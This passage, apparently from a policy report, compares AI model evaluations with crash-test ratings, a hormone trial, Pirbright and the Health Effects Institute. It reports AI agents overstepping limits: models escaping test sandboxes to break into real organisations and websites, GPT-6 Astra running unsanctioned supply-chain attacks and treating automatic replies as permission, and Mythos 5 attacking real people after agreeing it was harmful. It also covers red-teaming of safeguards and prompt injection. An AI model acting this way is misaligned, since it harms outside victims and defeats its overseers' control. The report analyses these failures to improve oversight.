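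AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, about nine weeks after the incident, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI could resume most of its work. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, AISI had tightened its control of internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran, and changed how it designed them. Staff now have to justify internet access, which used to be the default in these tests.

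AISI described this as a first phase. "Most" also implies that some evaluations had not restarted. In August, AISI had said it would search past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, and that METR would conduct an independent review. The two were still discussing the review's scope. On 23 October, AISI published its own investigation of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

Testers can study the same behaviour in a simulated outside world without endangering anybody. In late September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But a model may recognise the simulation and behave differently in it, so a clean result would be weaker evidence of safety than this bad result is of danger.

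### A fault that several developers shared

Concentration caused a different problem at Irregular, a private company that builds and runs cyber evaluations for several developers. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. After a wider search, Anthropic put the total at four, all in evaluations that Irregular had built. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

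OpenAI reported that one of its models had broken into a real website during one of Irregular's tests for a similar reason. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* adds that Irregular traced the incidents in its customers' disclosures to a single fault in one evaluation scenario. Developers who build their own tests also make mistakes, and in July agents escaped from one of OpenAI's internal evaluations, but mistakes made separately don't usually affect several companies at once.

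The argument in *Probing the Improbable* applies to these tests. Suppose a properly sealed test harms an outsider once in a million runs. If staff have wired one test in a hundred wrongly, and those tests harm an outsider once in 20 runs, the average risk is about one in 2,000 per run. Checking that the seal is in place just before each batch of runs would reduce that risk far more than improving the seal, which would hardly affect it.

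### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026, scientists published an open letter about these failures. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* counts 463 signatories from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories want anyone who develops, deploys or tests models that can carry out cyberattacks to start by "air gapping" them, or keeping them on machines with no link to an outside network. They also call for an international body to set standards for giving models internet access more safely. Organisations would have to report containment failures to this body, and the reports would eventually become public.

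CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the signatories think voluntary commitments are not enough. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He regards the incidents mainly as engineering failures, not signs of a threat to human existence. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems.

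LeCun's diagnosis barely weakens the proposal. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* notes that the letter also attributes some of the incidents to a lapse in standard security practice. Standards and incident reports are the usual remedy for engineering failures. The disagreement is over whether companies and testers will fix the failures without an outside body that can hold them to a standard.

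A strict air gap would be hard for a government tester that borrows its models, because it needs a link to the developer's servers. Without that link, it would have to obtain the weights or test at the developer's premises. A narrower rule would allow the link and block all other connections, with local copies of any software the agent would otherwise download. This protects outsiders almost as well, provided that the block works and agents can't reach the rest of the internet through the developer.

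Sealed tests would also be less realistic and may underestimate what the model could do, because the agent can't look things up as an attacker can. A local copy of the useful material should keep this error small for most tests. If every tester adopted the same standard, a flaw in it would affect them all, as Irregular's fault affected its customers. A standard that sets the required result but allows different designs would reduce that danger.

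### Rules for running a dangerous trial

Someone outside the team should have to approve a trial before it begins. Smallpox researchers have to satisfy a WHO committee, whereas Defra had an interest in not finding fault with Pirbright. AISI is part of a government department, and none of its three announced changes gives an outsider a vote on whether a test goes ahead. METR's planned review covers a test that has already happened.

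Approvers who understand the work and have no stake in it are hard to find. Few people outside CERN could have checked its calculations, and many of those who could check an AI test work for the developers. National institutes could review one another's most dangerous trials, though they may go easy on a partner that will soon review them. Requiring approval for every evaluation would also use up much of a 30-day access period, so the rule would need a threshold. The obvious tests to cover first are those with an open internet connection and no filters.

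The body should then increase the danger in stages. In AISI's test, 8% of runs went wrong. If each run had carried that risk independently, there would have been an 82% chance of seeing the problem within the first 20 runs, and careful review at that point could have prevented the other 102. AISI could also have tested on a sealed network before allowing any internet access. But staging has limits. In BORAX-I, a long series of mild results led the engineers to underestimate the last one. At each stage, the barriers should therefore be strong enough to contain a result much worse than predicted.

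Live monitoring shortens an accident that approval and staging have failed to prevent. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that the technology chief of the National Cyber Security Centre warned that detection after the fact "will not be enough". A monitor also raises false alarms. Suppose it catches nine bad runs in ten and wrongly flags one harmless run in 20. In AISI's 122 runs, it would have raised about 15 alarms, nine of them genuine, and staff could easily have checked them all. In the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, it would have raised about 7,000 false alarms to find a handful of real incidents. A monitor this accurate suits a small number of very dangerous tests, but routine testing needs a more accurate one or a better-sealed test environment.

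An alarm achieves little unless the person who receives it can stop the trial. AISI's security team had that power and used it within an hour. At Pirbright, people had known about the drain for years, but those who worried about it could not get it repaired. The power to stop a trial should belong to someone whose own work doesn't depend on the result. When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can also stop the trial by cutting off access, but only if it knows that something is wrong, which the tester may be reluctant to admit.

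The tester has to report an incident because the victims may not notice it. SC Media reports that two of the organisations that Anthropic's models had entered did not know until Anthropic told them. AISI's public account lets other testers correct similar weaknesses in their own systems, just as the results of a successful trial would. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that in October the British government promised to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. A near miss shows how well the barriers work without serious harm being done. But if a report leads only to punishment, staff will learn to classify fewer events as near misses. SC Media also suggests that testers record how they configured each evaluation, so that when a fault is found they can tell which runs it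 affected.

Someone must also pay for the damage, and English courts have ruled more than once on claims involving Pirbright. In *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), auctioneers claimed that a virus had escaped from the institute and closed the cattle markets where they worked. The judge held that even if this was true, the institute owed them nothing, because it had not damaged their property. After the 2007 outbreak, farmers whose animals had stayed healthy sued for the income they had lost under the restrictions, and failed in 2009 for much the same reason. Much of the cost of an escape can therefore fall on people who had no say in the trial and can't recover their losses.

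The threat of a lawsuit may make a company more careful, but it has less effect on a public body, because taxpayers cover the damages and the officials who approved the trial seldom lose anything. A government could instead charge the expected harm to the trial's budget in advance. A trial with a 1% chance of causing £147 million of damage, the total for the 2007 outbreak, would carry a charge of £1.47 million. The money would go into a fund that compensated victims without requiring them to prove negligence. The experimenter would then have a reason to spend up to £1.47 million on removing the risk, for example by installing a new drain. The body would benefit from a low estimate of the risk, so someone else should make the estimate.

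## How test results change an industry

A public body can run a trial safely and still waste the money if no firm acts on the result. Because it usually has no power to order a change, it publishes the result in a form that lets people compare products. Buyers or regulators then turn against the worst ones, and makers redesign them. Crash testing has worked this way since the late 1970s, and researchers have used road deaths to check whether cars with better ratings are safer. A large American hormone trial changed prescribing much faster, but doctors still disagree about which women its findings apply to. AI testers publish less and report many faults privately to developers.

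### From dummy to stars

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has tested cars for its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) since model year 1979. In the original test, a car hits a barrier at 35 mph with belted dummies in the front seats. This is 5 mph faster than the test in the federal safety standard, which gives the car about 36% more energy to absorb. The programme has no pass mark, so a car with very poor results can stay on sale.

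Instruments in the dummies measure the load on each thigh bone and the deceleration of the chest and head. Engineers convert the head's deceleration into the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), a number that is higher for a harder or longer blow. The federal standard limits HIC to 1,000, chest deceleration to 60 times gravity (60 g) and the load on each thigh bone to 2,250 pounds.

NHTSA at first published only the measurements, which meant little to most buyers. It introduced stars for model year 1994, and *The New Car Assessment Program* (1995) explains that they rest on formulas for the probability of injury. The original formulas were

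P(head) = 1 / (1 + e^(5.02 − 0.00351 × HIC))

P(chest) = 1 / (1 + e^(5.55 − 0.0693 × chest g)).

The chance of a severe injury to the head, the chest or both is 1 − (1 − P(head)) × (1 − P(chest)). A car got five stars if that chance was 10% or less, four if it was up to 20%, three if it was up to 35%, and two if it was up to 45%.

*Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (Kahane, 1994) gives average readings of 1,052 for HIC and 54.9 g for the chest in cars from 1979 to 1982. A car with these readings would have a 33% chance of causing a severe injury and would get three stars. The averages for 1987 to 1991 were 827 and 46.5 g, which give 19% and four stars. If the newer car's HIC had been 100 higher, it would also have got three stars. NHTSA usually crashed one car of each model, so luck could decide a rating. In 1995, Congress's auditors at GAO questioned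 in *Highway Safety* whether the results were consistent enough, and warned that unreliable results could mislead buyers.

Euro NCAP, which published its first results in 1997, scored cars in points instead of probabilities. In its early frontal test, each of four body regions could earn four points. A head injury criterion (HIC) of 650 or less earned all four for the head, 1,000 or more earned none, and a reading halfway between earned two. The frontal test was worth 16 points and the side tests 18. Lie and Tingvall (2002) report in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* that the boundaries between stars were at 8, 16, 24 and 32 points. The points measured how closely a car followed best design practice and were never meant to predict what would happen in a particular crash.

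### What carmakers did

In model year 1979, fewer than a quarter of American cars met the federal standard's limits at NCAP's higher speed of 35 mph. From 1986 to 1991, more than 60% did, although no law required it. Consumers, insurers and carmakers had all seen the results, and Kahane thought carmakers had begun to design for the higher speed.

In Europe, carmakers protested that Euro NCAP's tests were too severe for any car to earn four stars, but a Volvo did so within months. The Rover 100, a small car based on a 1980 design, got one star. Its sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it before the end of 1997. Few models have suffered so badly, but even a small loss of sales can justify paying for a few more kilograms of steel.

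The improvements in the United States can't all be credited to the ratings. During the same years, the federal standard began to require airbags or automatic seat belts, which would have improved the test results anyway. The tests also measure only how well cars protect dummies, so researchers had to compare the ratings with what happened to people in real crashes.

### Whether better-rated cars save lives

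Comparing death rates between models doesn't reliably show which car is safer, because safer cars may attract safer drivers. Kahane quotes figures of 60 deaths a year per million registered Volvo 740s and 760s, and 520 per million Chevrolet Corvettes, but a Corvette is surely not nine times as dangerous in the same crash. Adjusting for the driver's age and sex doesn't solve the problem. The Chevrolet Nova and the four-door Toyota Corolla were essentially the same car, yet after such an adjustment Novas had 95% of the expected deaths and Corollas 70%.

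Kahane avoided this problem by studying head-on collisions between two cars. Both drivers are in the same crash, so it hardly matters which one was drunk or speeding. He found 396 fatal collisions in which both drivers wore seat belts and NHTSA had tested both models. He then used the cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex to calculate how many drivers of each kind of car would be expected to die.

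In 125 of these collisions, one car had recorded more than 56 g in the dummy's chest and the other 56 g or less. Kahane expected 68.2 deaths among drivers of the cars with high readings, but 80 died. In the cars with low readings, he expected 77.6 deaths and 74 drivers died. The better cars therefore reduced the risk by

1 − (74/80) / (77.6/68.2) = 19%.

Dividing the cars in other ways gave reductions of 14% to 26%, and Kahane's overall estimate was 15% to 25%. The highest figure came from a formula fitted to the same crashes, so it is probably a little too high.

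Thigh loads predicted deaths about as well as chest readings did, although leg injuries seldom kill. Kahane noted that well-designed cars tend to have low readings everywhere. A low thigh load may therefore be a sign of good design and not a cause of survival. If so, a maker that only padded the area around the knees would improve its score without saving many lives.

Lie and Tingvall used a similar method for Swedish crashes between 1994 and 2000. They looked at collisions that killed or severely injured at least one driver and, for each star rating, divided the number of casualties in cars with that rating by the number in the other cars. The ratio was 0.61 (127 to 208) for three-star cars and 0.92 for two-star cars. They concluded that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating.

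Some of this advantage came from weight, because the three-star cars were on average 190 kg heavier than the two-star cars. After Lie and Tingvall completely removed the effect of weight, the risk was 16% lower in three-star cars and 21% lower in four-star cars than in two-star cars. Only 59 of the severe crashes involved a four-star car. The method also can't rule out that drivers of highly rated cars wore their seat belts more often, although Lie and Tingvall thought this unlikely to explain the result. They found no clear benefit for minor injuries, some of which, such as neck injuries, can cause lasting harm.

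Later Swedish comparisons have supported the main finding. In 2010, the risk of fatal or serious injury was 23% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, and the risk of death was 68% lower, plus or minus 32 points. In more recent data on about 200,000 crashes, these reductions were 22% and 40%. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005), which covers tests by the insurers' institute, IIHS, also found a clear trend towards fewer deaths in better-rated vehicles, though not in every group of vehicles.

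Critics of the American programme argue that carmakers are only tuning belts and airbags for one violent crash. Among belted drivers in American crash data, 1.66% suffered serious or fatal injuries in cars from 1961 to 1989, and 1.39% in cars from 2010 to 2021, a difference that could be due to chance. Crashes as severe as the NCAP test also account for less than a tenth of severe injuries, which is a good reason to test at lower speeds as well. But the injury rates are weaker evidence than the comparisons of cars in the same collision, which support the ratings. The rates also combine deaths with serious injuries, while the benefit in the Swedish data is largest for deaths.

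### Strong on one side

IIHS introduced its small overlap test in 2012. A car hits a barrier at 40 mph with only the outer quarter of its front, as if its corner had struck a tree or pole. The impact misses most of the structure that absorbs energy in an ordinary frontal crash. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a "good" rating.

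All these tests hit the driver's side. In IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers repeated the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating. The Toyota RAV4 would have been rated poor. The crash pushed its structure in 13 inches further than on the driver's side, and a door opened. On the Nissan Rogue, a pillar that held a door tore off.

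Only those two cars looked different from one side to the other. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but were also much weaker on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or slightly thicker metal on the driver's side. Neither a buyer nor an engineer who took the bumper off could have seen this. When IIHS repeated its older moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of two of the models, it found little difference between the sides. Makers sell the same designs in countries that drive on the left, where testers hit the other side of the car.

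Some makers strengthened only the driver's side, which was the side that IIHS tested. This is some of the best evidence that testing changes cars, because airbag laws and general progress can't easily explain it. Makers did have other reasons to start with the driver's side. IIHS had encouraged them to do so if this let them change more models quickly, and every car has a driver but not always a passenger.

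The institute's remedy was a separate passenger-side rating, introduced in 2017. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reports that none of the midsize cars in the first group had a poor or marginal structure. In a later group of small SUVs, five of seven earned a good rating overall, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. IIHS had also considered choosing the side at random, as it did in its roof strength test, Mays reported for Cars.com. An automaker that strengthened only one side would then have an even chance of a bad rating. Random choice requires no extra crashes, but separate ratings give buyers results for both sides.

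### When almost every car does well

A rating becomes less useful to buyers as makers respond to it. Kahane combined the measurements from each test into one score. Cars with poor scores made up 49% of the cars from 1979 to 1982, but only 9% of those from 1987 to 1991. Suppose a good car carries 20% less risk than a poor one. Compared with choosing at random, a buyer who insisted on a good car would have cut the risk by 11% in the early period, but by only 2% in the later one.

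The tester can keep an easy test to stop standards slipping, but it needs a harder one to encourage further improvement. By 2016, most models had earned good ratings in IIHS's moderate overlap test for more than a decade, and IIHS has since added a dummy in the back seat. Auto Express reports that Euro NCAP introduced a moving barrier in 2020 to find out which cars endanger people in smaller ones. In 2023, Euro NCAP made top marks depend partly on whether a car can detect a child left inside. A car that earned five stars in 2010 therefore may not earn them under today's tests, so the year of the test matters to buyers of used cars.

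Making a test harder does not always make it more useful. Kahane found no significant difference in the risk of death between cars with exceptionally good scores and those with average ones, so a new star for the best cars might have rewarded design changes that saved no lives. It makes more sense to look for crashes that still kill people. IIHS justified its passenger-side work by noting that more than 1,600 front-seat passengers had died in frontal crashes in 2014. Carmakers also need several years' notice to redesign a car, whereas AI developers can improve their systems enough within months to make a test too easy.

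### The hormone trial of 2002

In the 1990s, doctors commonly prescribed a pill of oestrogen and progestin to women after menopause. It relieved hot flushes, and many doctors believed it also prevented heart disease. Women who took hormones had fewer heart attacks, but they also tended to be healthier and better off than women who didn't, so the comparison couldn't show whether the hormones were responsible.

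Only a large trial that randomly assigned women to the pill or a placebo could settle the question. The manufacturer already had a market of almost 6 million American women and much to lose from a bad result. It did pay for a smaller trial in women with heart disease, which found no overall protection in 1998. That trial didn't show whether healthy women should take the pill. The US National Institutes of Health paid for a trial in mostly healthy women as part of the Women's Health Initiative.

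The researchers enrolled 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 who still had a uterus. They planned to follow them for about eight and a half years but stopped the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the harms outweighed the benefits. Compared with women on the placebo, every 10,000 women who took the pill for a year had about 7 more cases of coronary heart disease, 8 more strokes, 8 more blood clots in the lungs and 8 more invasive breast cancers. They also had 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures.

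The risk to any one woman was small, but 8 extra breast cancers per 10,000 women a year would mean about 4,800 a year among 6 million users. A doctor with 50 such patients would expect one extra case every 25 years and would never notice the pattern.

Prescriptions fell quickly because doctors and patients could stop the treatment at once, whereas a carmaker has to design a new model and wait for people to buy it. *Economic return from the Women's Health Initiative estrogen plus progestin clinical trial* (2014) estimates that the trial led to 4.3 million fewer users of the combined hormones between 2003 and 2012. In its model, the drop in use prevented 126,000 breast cancers and 76,000 cases of cardiovascular disease, but caused 263,000 more fractures. The trial cost $260 million and had an estimated net return of $37.1 billion, or about $140 per dollar spent.

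This figure depends on how many women would have kept taking the pill without the trial. The model estimates that number by extending earlier trends, and its 95% confidence interval for the figure runs from $23.1 billion to $51.2 billion. According to Fred Hutch (2014), the cancer centre where several of the researchers worked, most of the value came from lower spending on the pills themselves. The public institute that sponsored the trial also funded the estimate. Even if the true return was a tenth of the estimate, the trial was still an excellent use of public money.

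Doctors then argued about which women the findings applied to. The women in the trial were 63 years old on average, while most women who want hormones for hot flushes are around 50. In 2007, the investigators combined this trial with a companion trial of oestrogen alone and compared the results by how long ago each woman had reached menopause. Hormones raised the risk of heart disease in women more than 20 years past menopause. For those less than 10 years past it, the estimated risk was lower than with a placebo, but the difference could have been due to chance.

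The findings also covered only one combination of drugs at one dose. The Hospitalist's *What is the clinical and economic return on taxpayers’ $260M investment* notes that use of oestrogen alone fell sharply too after 2002, although it was a different treatment. The companion trial later found no increase in breast cancer from oestrogen alone. Some younger women therefore probably gave up a treatment that suited them. In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it would remove prominent warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from menopausal hormone products. Defenders of the trial reply that it answered its intended question, whether older women should take the pill to prevent chronic disease. The 2002 announcement might have done less harm if it had given the risks for each age group separately, though the trial had too few younger women to estimate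 their risks precisely.

### What AI testers publish and what they tell developers

AISI publishes some of its results in detail. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) came with a technical report on a test AISI ran before the model's public release. The test simulated a hacking exercise in which the model could attack software outside its task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's filters off, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Even when AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the task to certain local systems, Astra occasionally attacked others.

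This report lets readers compare three models from one company, but a hospital can't use it to choose between Astra, Claude and Gemini the way a car buyer can use crash ratings. CAISI did compare companies' models in September 2025. It found that agents built on a DeepSeek model from China were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. But much of its testing of American models has stayed private, and in June 2026 the administration reportedly stopped it from publishing assessments.

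Private reports have nevertheless led developers to fix their products. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for customers. A skilled attacker could have used them to take over the agent's computer session. OpenAI fixed both within one business day of being told.

From May 2025 through the launch of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that summer, AISI concentrated on the filters meant to stop both products from helping with biological weapons. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. The two teams spoke roughly weekly. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change its products, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters. According to OpenAI, AISI judged the full system substantially stronger by the end,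 because a general method of getting around it by then required sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms.

*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar repairs by Anthropic, which patched several weaknesses that government testers had found in its filters. One finding led the company to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have blocked only one version of the attack. Even so, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes a later version of the filters, admits that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

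These repairs were much faster than the redesign of a car, but the public knows about them mainly because the companies chose to describe them. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refers readers to the companies' posts for the details. Companies have much more reason to describe faults they fixed than warnings they ignored. A public list giving only each finding's severity, report date and repair date would show how many remained open without revealing how to exploit them.

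Private reporting also leaves buyers unaware of faults, so they can't avoid a developer that is slow to repair them. It worked in these cases because the developers wanted to fix the faults, and it might not work with a developer that didn't.

### Publishing without giving a recipe

A detailed account of how to defeat a model's filters may help an attacker more than a developer, at least until the developer has fixed the flaws. Car crash ratings don't carry this risk, because nobody can use a rating to make a car crash.

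Suppose ten developers' models share a weakness that attackers have a 3% chance of discovering each month. If the tester tells only one developer, attackers have a 31% chance of discovering the weakness within a year, while the other nine models are still exposed. If the tester tells all ten and they repair it within a month, attackers have a 3% chance of discovering it first. If the tester published the weakness immediately, all ten developers would also learn of it, but attackers would have the method from the first day.

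The best policy is therefore usually to tell every affected developer first and publish later. Security researchers do much the same with flaws in ordinary software, and many allow 90 days before they publish. The deadline matters because a developer that expects permanent secrecy can put off the repair. But a tester that borrows a company's model may have promised to keep the model's faults confidential. It would then have to describe the general weakness to the company's rivals without revealing whose model had it.

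Delaying publication doesn't help when people have already downloaded an open-weight model, or when the information itself is dangerous. A correct method for making a pathogen more contagious is dangerous whichever model wrote it, and fixing the model later doesn't make the method safe to print. In these cases the tester can publish the score, the level of expertise it compared the model with and how confident it is in the result, while keeping the questions and answers secret.

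Developers also can't train a model on secret questions. As with IIHS's random choice of side, a developer that doesn't know what will come up has to improve the model generally. But outsiders can't check the score, so a flawed question or a badly configured test could give a false result for years. Another national institute with the right security clearances could repeat a sample of the tests and publish whether it got similar scores.

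Developers also need to hear about a tester's own failures. OpenAI writes that AISI told it on 3 August 2026 that OpenAI models were among those involved in the July incident, which AISI had noticed six days earlier.

### From one model to the next

A crash rating remains valid as long as the car's design stays the same. When Kahane matched tests to crashes, he accepted a result from an earlier model year only if the car was basically unchanged. AI developers replace their models much more often, and a new version may behave differently even if its name and price hardly change.

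AISI's tests of three OpenAI models show how misleading an old result can be. A tester relying on GPT-5.5's clean record would have expected no attacks from Astra, which completed one in more than a quarter of runs. Astra also often requested permission before an attack, which neither earlier model ever did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A tester who counted requests for permission as a sign of caution would have misread this behaviour.

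In its October investigation of the July incident, AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 increasingly clear evidence that its target was a real person who had no part in the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the evidence didn't reduce the rate of attacks. The model sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out, or wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. AISI found this kind of biased reasoning more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable Anthropic models. If such faults become more common as models improve, a good result for an old model gives little reassurance about its successor.

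Tests carry over to other models better than scores do. AISI built its simulation around incidents with earlier models and could run the same scenarios on all three OpenAI models. Many filters can carry over too, because they are separate systems that a developer can attach to its next model, though a more capable model may find ways round them. An attack that worked on one company's filters is worth trying on another's.

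Repeating old tests will find only the kinds of failure that testers already know about, and AISI describes spotting new ones as an urgent and open technical question. A testing body could reasonably run the old tests automatically on every new version, which takes little staff time, and have specialists spend most of their time looking for behaviour that no earlier model has shown. The specialists can do this before release only if they have the new model. When the White House reportedly asked developers to hold back their new models in September 2026, AISI still had its tests and its old results, but those results were for models that the companies were already replacing.

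AI testers also have no equivalent of Kahane's collision data. Nobody has yet compared the scores of many models with the harm they caused in use, so it is uncertain how much a better score reduces the danger. Lie and Tingvall needed six years of Swedish crashes to answer a similar question about cars, and few AI models stay in use that long. Incident reports could provide the data sooner if they identified the model and version, listed the safeguards that were on, and covered enough users to give a rate. Researchers would also have to allow for some models attracting more reckless users than others, as Corvettes do among cars.

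## Funding, independence and capture

Firms and buyers act on a tester's results only if they trust the tester. A public body is captured when it bends its work towards somebody else's interests. If firms and buyers discover the capture, they lose that trust, and if they don't, they act on bad results. The pressure can come from the firms the body tests, the government that pays for it, or its own staff and contractors. In the United States, carmakers and their regulator have shared the cost of an air pollution institute since 1980, so that neither would control the research. AI testers have weaker protection. Britain and the United States changed the names and tasks of their AI institutes in 2025, and in 2026 the American one lost two directors and stopped publishing its assessments.

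### Where the pressure comes from

Firms control the product a tester needs to examine, know how it works and can later offer the tester's staff well-paid jobs. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the philosopher Thomas Metcalf's reasons why AI is especially prone to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who recognise their own ignorance ask those companies for help. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that none of this has to involve corruption.

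A public tester that cares only about public safety may still give way to a firm. Suppose a developer lends the body four models a year, and testing each one prevents 10 units of harm. The body finds a fault, which the developer will repair in any case. Publishing the fault would do a further 8 units of good, because customers and rivals would learn from it, but there is a 30% chance that the developer would take offence and lend nothing for a year. The expected loss is 0.3 × 4 × 10 = 12 units, which is more than the 8 gained, so the body keeps quiet. If the numbers are the same for the next finding, it keeps quiet again, and the developer never has to make a threat. If the body had a legal right to the models, it would not risk losing access and would publish.

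A government can influence a testing body more openly, since it writes the mandate, appoints the director and sets the budget. It may also want its own country's firms to win, and so prefer harder tests for foreign products than for domestic ones. Such influence is difficult to separate from ordinary democratic control. An elected government is entitled to decide which dangers its agency should study, but if it also dictates the findings or decides which ones are released, the results are of little use to the industry.

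Staff, contractors and the places where they work gain from a programme's survival, whether or not anyone still learns from it. The US House of Representatives, for example, has 435 members, one for each district. Suppose a project costs $435 million, or $1 million for the taxpayers of each district, and will produce research worth $100 million to the whole country, or about $0.2 million per district. If its managers spread the contracts evenly over 230 districts, each of these gets about $1.9 million of work. A member who counts that work as a gain sees a net benefit of about $1.1 million for the district, so a majority votes for a project that costs the country $335 million more than it returns.

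A public body that is protected from one interest can still be influenced by others. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* predicts that lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies will press any central AI regulator for protection from competition.

### The Health Effects Institute

The US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry set up the Health Effects Institute in Boston to study exhaust fumes. Each side paid half so that neither could close the institute by withdrawing or dismiss its findings as the other's propaganda. The institute's first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor.

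According to the grant description on HigherGov, a database of federal awards, HEI's research committee invites competing proposals and chooses among them with the help of outside experts. The board must approve the whole selection. When a study is finished, a separate review committee assesses it and publishes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. This separation makes sense because people who chose a study and supervised it for years may want it to succeed. HEI also has studies audited and makes the results freely available. The sponsors have a say in the five-year plan that sets the research priorities, so they have more influence over the choice of topics than over the results.

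The design had its hardest test in the late 1990s. In 1993, Harvard researchers reported on about 8,000 adults in six American cities. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. A much larger study using American Cancer Society volunteers found a 17% difference. In 1997 the EPA relied on both studies when it set its first limits on fine particles, which would cost industry a great deal. Critics demanded the raw data, but the researchers refused because they had promised the participants confidentiality.

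HEI asked a new team under Daniel Krewski at the University of Ottawa to check the studies. The team obtained the data in confidence, compared them with the original records, and repeated the calculations. It got 28% for the six cities and 18% for the larger study. It then tried other statistical models, and the link between fine particles and deaths held in most of them. The team also found that the risk was greater for people with less education. In the larger study, sulphur dioxide was linked to deaths as well, which left some doubt about how much of the harm the particles alone caused.

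The Health Effects Institute's own *Annual Report 2025* describes the reanalysis as a landmark that people applauded at the time, but acceptance was only partial. The EPA went on using the studies. It became hard to argue that the Harvard team had miscalculated, but opponents of the limits continued to object that they couldn't see the data. Republicans on the House Science Committee subpoenaed the EPA for the data in 2013. In January 2021 the EPA, under President Trump, issued a rule that would have given less weight to studies whose data outsiders couldn't check, and a federal court threw it out within weeks. An independent body can settle whether a calculation is right, but opponents of the resulting regulations will usually find something else to dispute.

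HEI has also published findings that its sponsors can't have welcomed. Its 2010 review found strong evidence that traffic pollution makes children's asthma worse. A body under the carmakers' control would probably not have published such findings, though they don't prove that nobody influences the institute.

Funding for the Health Effects Institute (HEI) is no longer evenly split. Its *HEI Sponsors* describes support from the EPA and the motor industry as typically balanced, but in the year to June 2025 the EPA's grants for the main air pollution programme were $2.2 million, down from $4.3 million a year earlier, while industry gave $5.3 million. The EPA paid a further $5.1 million under contracts for energy research, so it supplied 56% of HEI's total revenue but much less than half of the money for the air pollution work that HEI was founded to do. The industry figure may include oil companies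 as well as carmakers, and the timing of grants may explain some of the fall in the EPA's share.

The EPA has since awarded HEI $15 million for the five years from September 2025, an average of $3 million a year, which is still well short of what industry gives. HEI spent $2.5 million more than it received in the year to June 2025, and its net assets have fallen from $10.6 million to $5.9 million in two years. This gives it more reason to keep its remaining sponsors happy. Its reviewers for energy research in 2025 also include employees of ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute, both of which fund it. They know the industry's equipment, and HEI names them openly alongside university and government scientists. All this gives industry more opportunity to influence HEI, but there is no sign so far that its findings have changed.

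### Projects that nobody stops

An institute with balanced sponsors may still continue research that has stopped being useful. *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) examined six American government programmes: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. Only the satellites were clearly worth what they cost. Linda Cohen told Michaud, in *LINDA R. COHEN, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, that she also thought the solar programme a technical success. She counted the other four as failures because the government did not change them when the technology looked unlikely to work. Disappointing technology alone would not have made them failures, she explained, because a government spends money on such programmes to learn whether something will work.

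The breeder reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee was meant to make more nuclear fuel than it used. The plan assumed that demand for electricity would keep growing fast, that uranium was scarce and that ordinary reactors would continue to sell well. By 1975 none of these assumptions still held. The government kept trying to build the reactor for another eight years while its estimated cost rose. It cut other breeder research to pay for the project, and so lost cheaper experiments that might have been useful later.

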